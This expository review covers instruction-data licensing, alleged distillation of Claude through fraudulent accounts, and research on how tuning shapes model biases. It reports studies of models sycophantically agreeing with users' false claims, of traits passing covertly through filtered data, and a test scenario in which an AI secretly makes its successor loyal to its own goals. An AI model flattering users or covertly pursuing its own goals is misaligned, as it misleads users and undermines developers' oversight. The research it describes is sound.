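Poor records also make it hard to tell who may use a dataset. Mahari and colleagues, a team of legal and machine-learning experts in the Data Provenance Initiative, checked 1,858 datasets from 44 collections, including Flan 2022, Alpaca and Dolly. They looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself, not the accompanying code. GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code each listed no licence for about 70% of the datasets. The team reduced this share to 31% by reading the original papers and project pages.

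The team disagreed with Hugging Face's licence category for about 65% of the datasets, mostly because Hugging Face had no licence on record. A label that is too permissive is riskier for users than a missing one. Hugging Face listed 462 of the datasets as open to commercial use. The team confirmed this for 176, found no data licence for 164, and found that the other 122 allowed only non-commercial or academic use. Contributors had often mistaken the code's licence for the data's. OpenAI's terms may account for some of the 122, because the team counted them as a non-commercial licence.

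Synthetic datasets made up 45.5% of the restricted group but only 12.8% of the commercially usable one. Creative writing, brainstorming and reasoning data often had restrictions, while translation and classification data usually did not. A company that followed every stated term in 2023 would have kept mostly the short-answer material typical of the early task collections, which would have affected how its models answered people.

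Licences also tend to disappear as people build on each other's work. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) followed 232,270 chains, each from a dataset to a model to an application. Their study covers AI data in general, including images. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no declared licence. Among chains with a licence at every step, 15,678 began with a dataset whose terms required derived works to keep the same conditions. Only 4.7% of those ended in an application with that type of licence, compared with 95.1% for permissive licences, which impose few conditions.

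The 95.1% does not prove that developers checked the permissive licences, because many would have chosen a permissive licence for their software anyway. Losing a licence condition from the record is not always a legal breach either. Mahari and colleagues explain that most of these licences were written for software, and that it remains unclear whether a trained model counts as a work derived from its data. They expect the American fair-use exception to give less protection to training on data created only for that purpose, such as instruction datasets, than to training on ordinary web pages, which have another purpose.

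### A teacher's terms of use

When data come from a commercial model, the company that runs the model may also limit what customers do with its output. Mahari and colleagues quote OpenAI's rule that customers may not "use output from the Services to develop models that compete with OpenAI". About 12% of the datasets they checked contained annotations from OpenAI's models.

The rule is part of OpenAI's contract with its customers. The Alpaca team accepted the terms by using OpenAI's service, but someone who only downloads Alpaca's data may never have agreed to them. Mahari and colleagues say that OpenAI might still have other legal claims, such as unfair competition. A copyright claim would depend on whether OpenAI owns any rights in its models' output.

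The Alpaca team allowed only academic use of their model, citing OpenAI's terms, LLaMA's non-commercial licence, and Alpaca's lack of adequate safety measures. Mahari and colleagues point out that WizardCoder's developers, by contrast, licensed their model for commercial use even though they had trained it on OpenAI data.

Databricks avoided the problem by having its employees write Dolly without AI tools, which let the company release the data for commercial use. In September 2023, Dolly had about 10 million monthly downloads on Hugging Face, compared with 100,000 for Alpaca. Automated downloads can inflate these counts, so the counts are weak evidence of how much the licence mattered. Dolly also has more than one origin, because some of its records include Wikipedia passages, which have their own licence.

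### The 2026 disputes over distillation

In 2026, the argument shifted from small research datasets to companies collecting data from a competitor's model. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Anthropic's model Claude.

| Company | Alleged exchanges | Main targets |
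|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, avoiding censored topics |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, images |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding, tool use |

Some of the alleged methods resemble ordinary dataset construction. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished response and write it out step by step. Kim and colleagues had used much the same method to get explanations from Codex for the CoT Collection.

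Anthropic accepts distillation in general, noting that AI companies routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. It complains that competitors used false accounts, broke its terms and got around its ban on commercial access from China. The company says it identified these competitors from IP addresses, request data and information from industry partners. It didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

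Other accusations made in 2026 include:

- **February.** OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and systematically harvested its models' outputs, as Just Security reports.
- **June.** Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of a larger campaign. Ofonagoro (2026), in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*, gives its alleged size.
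- **September.** On the 8th, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models. Two days later, Anthropic published a long report that also alleged misuse of personal data. As described in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), it accused Chinese laboratories of passing their own users' data to Claude. On the 30th, Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, reported similar allegations by OpenAI against Moonshot.

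China's commerce ministry called the US agencies' claims groundless. Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, an article in the state-run Global Times, report the ministry's argument that distillation is a neutral technique that American companies also use, and that calling it an attack is a double standard. This argument addresses complaints about distillation itself but not about the use of false accounts, where the ministry and its accusers disagree about the facts.

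After US officials accused Moonshot of building its Kimi K3 model on stolen capabilities, independent researchers also asked for better evidence. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that researchers saw no proof of distillation and that some credited the model's technical innovations.

Even if the accusations are true, it is unclear how much the data helped. Anthropic says the Chinese laboratories' rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole. The number of exchanges is also a poor guide to how much they helped. DeepSeek's alleged 150,000 exchanges equal only an eighth of the number of examples in OpenThoughts3, but much smaller datasets have led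 to large improvements in reasoning.

Anthropic also warns that models distilled without permission are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards. Results from open datasets suggest that whether safeguards carry over depends on what the prompts cover. Models trained on ShareGPT's broad conversations gave fewer toxic replies than ChatGPT, while training on OpenThoughts3's technical problems sharply lowered a model's safety score. The alleged campaigns focused on coding, tool use and reasoning, so their prompts were more like those in OpenThoughts3.

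It is unlikely that anyone could identify a model's teacher from the finished model alone. The model might call itself Claude because its developers trained it on Claude's answers, or because its pretraining data included such answers from the web. Ordinary data cleaning can also remove this clue. The Tülu 2 and Olmo 3 teams deleted examples that mentioned other AI systems or their developers, and a company that wanted to hide its model's teacher could do the same.

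## Do a tuned model's biases come from its instruction data or from pretraining?

Good records can show who wrote a training example, but not which of a tuned model's habits came from it. A habit that no developer chose, such as agreeing with a user who is wrong, could come from the instruction data, the model that wrote that data, or the base model.

### Cognitive biases before and after tuning

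In *Instructed to Bias*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2023) gave language models the kind of questions psychologists use to reveal irrational choices in people. One set tests the certainty effect, a preference for a sure gain over a gamble that pays more on average. In the control version, the model chooses between a 20% chance of $4,000 and a 25% chance of $3,000. In the treatment version, the chances are 80% and 100%. The $4,000 gamble pays slightly more on average in both versions, but people tend to switch to the $3,000 once it is certain. Another set tests belief bias, the habit of judging an argument by whether its conclusion sounds true.

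The bias score is how often a model chooses the option the bias favours in the treatment, minus how often it does so in the control. If those rates are 90% and 70%, the score is 0.20.

| Bias | T5 | Flan-T5 | Mistral 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty effect | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.29 |
| Belief bias, valid arguments | −0.03 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Belief bias, invalid arguments | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.05 | 0.31 |

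All six scores were higher after tuning, although T5's rise on the certainty effect was not statistically significant. Results for a third bias, the decoy effect, were mixed.

This shows that the biases appeared after tuning, but not that the models learned them from the instruction data. A base model can't show a consistent bias if its answers don't depend on the content of the question. In the decoy tests, GPT-3 chose the last option almost every time, whatever it was. Tuning might make a model's answers depend on the question, which would reveal a tendency it already had. Results from Mistral's base model give some support for this. When Itzhak and colleagues put unrelated choices in the prompt, such as one between a white and a black shirt, its certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, about the same as the tuned version's. But the other base models' scores stayed low.

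The team also scored the models differently, using the written answers of tuned models but comparing the probabilities of the possible answers for base models. Each base model had its own tuning data, so the comparison couldn't separate the effects of the base model from those of the tuning data. The team left open where the biases came from.

### Swapping the instruction data

Two years later, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, separated the effects of pretraining and instruction data by swapping the instruction data of two base models, which they call cross-tuning. They chose OLMo-7B and T5-11B because the existing tuned versions had opposite biases. On belief bias for valid arguments, OLMo tuned on Tülu 2 scored −0.32, while Flan-T5 scored 0.50. They tuned each base model on both Flan and Tülu 2, with three random seeds per combination,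 for a total of twelve models. OLMo tuned on Flan should resemble T5 tuned on Flan if the instruction data determined the biases, and the other OLMo models if the base model did.

#### Scoring 32 biases

Most of the 32 biases come from a benchmark of workplace decisions. In one test of anchoring, the model plays a quality assurance manager at a semiconductor company, who must decide what percentage of the testing equipment to use for a new procedure. The control prompt just asks for the percentage. The treatment prompt first asks whether the manager intends to allocate more than 74%, an arbitrary number that should not affect the decision. If the model answers $a_1$ to the control and $a_2$ to the treatment, the simplified score is

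$$m = \frac{k\,(a_1 - a_2)}{\max(a_1, a_2)}$$

where $k$ is 1 or −1, whichever makes the expected bias positive. Here it is −1. A model that answers 40% to the control and 60% to the treatment scores 0.33, and one that gives the same answer to both scores 0.

Individual bias scores were unreliable. The three OLMo models trained on Tülu 2 scored −0.03, −0.68 and 0.10 on negativity bias, the tendency to give bad news too much weight, although their MMLU scores were within a point of each other. Itzhak and colleagues therefore treated each model's scores as the coordinates of a point and checked which models lay close together.

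#### Which models resemble each other?

They measured this with the silhouette score. If $a$ is a model's average distance from the others in its group and $b$ is its average distance from the models in the other group, its silhouette is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

An average near 1 means the two groups are compact and well separated, and an average near 0 means the grouping explains almost nothing. The last column of the table covers six models that other developers had made by tuning Llama 2 or Mistral on ShareGPT or Tülu 2.

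| How the models are grouped | OLMo and T5, one score per bias | OLMo and T5, one score per scenario | Llama 2 and Mistral, one score per scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.014 | 0.006 | −0.001 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| By base model | 0.104 | 0.066 | 0.096 |

Grouping by base model worked better than grouping by instruction data every time, but even 0.104 is weak on a scale that goes up to 1. In the first column, models with the same base were on average only 11% closer to each other than to the rest, and models with the same instruction data were 4% closer.

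Individual biases varied too. These are averages over the three seeds:

| Base model | Instruction data | Belief bias, valid arguments | Endowment effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo | Flan | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| OLMo | Tülu 2 | −0.20 | −0.55 |
| T5 | Flan | 0.10 | −0.18 |
| T5 | Tülu 2 | 0.08 | −0.06 |

Changing the data barely changed belief bias, while changing the base model reversed its sign. The data made a large difference to OLMo's endowment effect, the tendency to overvalue things one owns. That difference may come from the training method, though, because the original OLMo tuned on Tülu 2 scored −0.01.

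#### How far does the result go?

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that biases originate mainly in pretraining, but several features of their experiment made that outcome more likely. About 31% of Tülu 2 comes from Flan, so the two datasets differed less than the two base models did. The Llama 2 and Mistral comparison has the same problem because Tülu 2 also includes ShareGPT conversations. The team cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000, so they did not test the effect of the full dataset. They also limited T5's answers to 128 tokens, less than the average ShareGPT answer, so T5 could not learn from anything past that limit in many Tülu 2 conversations.

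To save computing time, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) instead of adjusting all the weights. LoRA freezes each original weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction to it,

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The rank $r$ limits how many independent directions it can have. This may keep a tuned model closer to its base. The Llama 2 and Mistral models had full tuning and showed the same pattern, which makes LoRA an unlikely explanation for the whole result.

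Differences attributed to pretraining may also reflect more than the training text, because OLMo and T5 differ in size and architecture, and the team used separate training settings for each. Finally, the method can only explain differences between tuned models. If Flan and Tülu 2 strengthened a bias equally, grouping the models would not reveal that effect.

### Sycophancy after instruction tuning

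Sycophancy means agreeing with users' views whether or not they are right. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2023) compared Google's PaLM models with Flan-PaLM, the versions tuned on Flan data. In each prompt, a user described their own views and then asked for the model's opinion on politics, philosophy or language research. The 8-billion-parameter tuned model gave the user's opinion 26.0% more often than its base model.

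Flan consists mostly of academic tasks, so it is not obvious why training on it would make a model more sycophantic. Wei and colleagues suggest that Flan has no examples that distinguish a user's opinion from an instruction, so the model follows both. Pretraining mattered too, since larger base models were also more sycophantic, with the rate rising by 19.8% from 8 to 62 billion parameters.

The tuned models also agreed with users about false arithmetic. Nearly all of them rejected the claim that 1 + 1 = 956446, but accepted it once the user said it was true. To correct this, the team turned labelled examples from 17 datasets into true or false claims and added a randomly chosen user opinion, agreeing or disagreeing, to each. They kept only claims that the model could already judge, because otherwise it might treat the user's opinion as useful evidence. Brief fine-tuning on this data made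 the larger models almost perfect on the arithmetic test, though the smallest began agreeing with every false sum. On opinion questions, the models matched the user 4.7% to 10.0% less often. Instruction data can therefore reduce sycophancy as well as increase it.

#### Did the base model already have the tendency?

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026), in *Many Biases, One Circuit*, looked inside models for the source of a related tendency to abandon correct answers when given misleading cues. They added cues such as "I think the answer is B" to multiple-choice questions and counted how often a model switched away from a correct answer. In three of the five models they tested this way, resetting eight attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) to their state without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switches, while resetting random heads reversed at most 8%.

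Those heads were already active in the base models. When Gupta and colleagues copied the base model's weights for these heads into a tuned model, the tuned model gave in to cues about as often as before. Tuning changed when the heads had an effect. After training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without any cues, the Llama 3.1 8B base model gave in to cues in chat format at least as often as a model trained on the 939,000 examples of Tülu 3. Even 200 programming examples had much the same effect, so data that contains no sycophancy can evidently bring it out.

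This also shows why comparisons between base and tuned models can mislead. Most of the base models rarely answered correctly in chat format, so they had few correct answers to abandon. In plain text they answered better and gave in often. In the plain-text tests, tuning significantly reduced how often models gave in for four of six models and increased it for one. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports instead that base models almost never follow such cues, and that tuning strengthens the internal signal for them three- to fivefold. Prompt format might explain part of the disagreement.

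The later stages of training also matter. The final round of reinforcement learning strengthened the effect of cues in 12 of 13 comparisons. Meta's tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B was less susceptible to cues than the Tülu 3 version, although both started from the same base model. The evidence is mostly limited to multiple choice, since the heads contributed only modestly to sycophantic free-form answers.

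### Stances, style and taste

The opinions a model expresses in ordinary answers depend much more on the instruction data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tuned four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on either WildChat or Alpaca. They used the same crossed design as cross-tuning, but with full tuning and two datasets that have little in common. They asked the models 550 questions on subjects such as immigration and abortion, and GPT-4o classified each answer as supportive, neutral or opposed.

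Training the 3-billion-parameter Llama on WildChat raised the average probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of the run. Training the same model on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 and raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15. Models trained on WildChat were also more neutral on the other topics. Bhatia and colleagues think this is because GPT-3.5, which wrote many of WildChat's replies, tended to avoid taking sides. A model can learn to answer this way without changing the answer it would give if pressed to take a side, so the test measures expressed opinions better than any underlying values.

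They also found that later training on preferences usually changed these stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers in a standard dataset tend to take similar positions. However, one method raised support on climate change by 0.27, more than Alpaca had raised it on immigration.

#### What students take from a teacher

If WildChat's neutrality came from GPT-3.5, a student may pick up other habits from its teacher. Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024), in *LLM See, LLM Do*, trained students on answers to Alpaca's prompts from either LLaMA-2 7B or Mixtral, a stronger model. When a student had to choose the better of two texts, its agreement with its teacher rose by up to 13.2% after training. Training on Mixtral's answers also raised LLaMA-2 7B's agreement with human judges from 52% to 56%, while training on LLaMA-2 7B's answers lowered Mixtral's from 67% to 57%.

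Other traits did not simply pass from teacher to student. Students' scores for social stereotypes changed by as much as 36%, but a student's score could fall even when its teacher's was higher. Answers more than doubled in length both when LLaMA-2 7B learned from Mixtral and when Mixtral learned from LLaMA-2 7B. If students had just copied their teacher's usual length, one model's answers should have become shorter.

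Sentence structure seems to transfer more directly. *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity* (2026) finds that student models reproduce their teacher's characteristic sequences of parts of speech in new answers, even after formatting markers are removed. Such patterns could help identify a model's teacher from a list of candidates, even if its developers have deleted every mention of the teacher's name. However, these students were trained in controlled experiments, and it would be harder to identify the teachers of a commercial model that had many.

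### Subliminal learning

In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that a trait can pass through data that has no apparent connection with it. They called this subliminal learning. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the procedure:

1. A system prompt tells the teacher that it loves owls.
2. The teacher continues short sequences of numbers.
3. Software discards any answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
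4. A student trains on the remaining sequences, without the system prompt.

The student may then name the owl as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues held that this works only if teacher and student share a base model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) explain the theory behind this condition in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*. When two models start from the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights towards the teacher's. The same training would not be expected to move a student with different starting weights in that direction.

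The condition now looks too strict for small models. Tang and colleagues trained many pairs of models and recorded how much the probability of the teacher's favourite animal rose. The table covers small Pythia models and counts a run as a success if the probability rose more in the student than in every comparison model that had no biased teacher.

| Teacher and student | Successful runs | Median rise in successful runs |
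|---|---|---|
| Same base model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 points |

The effect can occur without a shared base model, but it is then usually tiny. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers the explanation that a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity, and that part of this direction is specific to that model.

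The training method also matters. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared with full tuning. It also depended on context. One student, trained with the standard system prompt of its base model, Qwen, mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with that prompt and 12.9% without it. Feng and colleagues later adjusted the learning rate separately for each rank and found instead that the effect weakened as the rank rose. After training on 25,800 number sequences from a cat-loving teacher, a rank-1 student named the cat 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a fully tuned one. Full tuning could also transmit the preference, but it needed far more data.

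This complicates the cross-tuning result. Restricting how much the student could change made it more likely to take on the teacher's trait, although such a restriction might be expected to preserve what the student learned in pretraining.

Number sequences are not instruction data, but similar effects occur in ordinary text. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) reports that training on faithful paraphrases raised a model's preference for dolphins by about 19 percentage points, even when the text contradicted that preference. In a variant called phantom transfer, a biased teacher answers Alpaca's prompts, and a filter removes every answer that refers to the teacher's favourite subject. The bias can still reach student models from other families. Feng and colleagues note that people and language models can often find traces of the preference in the remaining answers, so the transfer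 may be ordinary learning from subtle hints.

For most open datasets, the risk of hidden transfer is probably low because the teacher and student models come from different families, as with Alpaca. The risk is greater when a lab uses one of its models to write training data for another model with the same base.

### What survives tuning in "Alignment Pretraining"

While the cross-tuning experiment used existing base models, Tice and colleagues changed the pretraining text. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens and varied only the material about AI. One model had the ordinary text, and another had text with most discussion of AI filtered out. For the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems behaved either well or badly in risky situations.

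The test gave each model a scenario and two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make the successor loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios drawn from articles but not those drawn from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Harmful choice, article scenarios | Harmful choice, textbook scenarios |
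|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI filtered out | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The last model also improved on the textbook scenarios, which shows that it had learned more than the right answers to particular questions. After instruction tuning on Dolci Instruct, all four models were also trained on 270,000 pairs of preferred and rejected answers. On the article scenarios, with a system prompt calling for good behaviour, the model with ordinary pretraining still made the harmful choice 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI.

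Bad examples had a less lasting effect. After the same tuning, the model pretrained on text about badly behaved AI made fewer harmful choices than the one with ordinary pretraining. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to remove. However, adding stories of badly behaved AI only near the end of pretraining caused a lasting increase in harmful choices.

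The models were small, and the team had the resources for only one run of each. Choosing between two described actions is also much simpler than carrying out a long task. The tuning wasn't a strong test of what instruction data can do, because its safety examples mostly concerned toxic or dangerous requests, not deception or the pursuit of power.

### Which traits has each stage moved?

| Trait | Effect of instruction data | Effect of pretraining or the base model |
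|---|---|---|
| Pattern of cognitive biases | Small | Larger, but still weak |
| Giving in to a misleading cue | Brings it out in chat format | Supplies the heads responsible |
| Repeating a user's opinion | Flan increased it; targeted data reduced it | Larger base models did it more |
| Stance on political questions | Large, within a few hundred steps | Not isolated |
| Sentence structure and taste in answers | Moves towards the teacher's | Not isolated |
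| Arbitrary preferences hidden in data | Can pass from teacher to student | Usually needs a shared base model |
| Choices in AI safety scenarios | Moderate, with preference training | Large and lasting |

One explanation for this pattern is that instruction tuning changes the traits that its example answers demonstrate. Every answer has a sentence structure and a tone, and many take a position, so the loss acts on those traits directly. Hardly any answers in Flan or Tülu 2 involve a choice between a gamble and a sure gain, so training puts little pressure on how a model makes that choice. Sycophancy partly fits this explanation, because adding examples in which the user's opinion was irrelevant reduced it. But the explanation doesn't account for why 200 ordinary examples made a model give in to cues, or how a preference for owls can pass to a model through a list of numbers.
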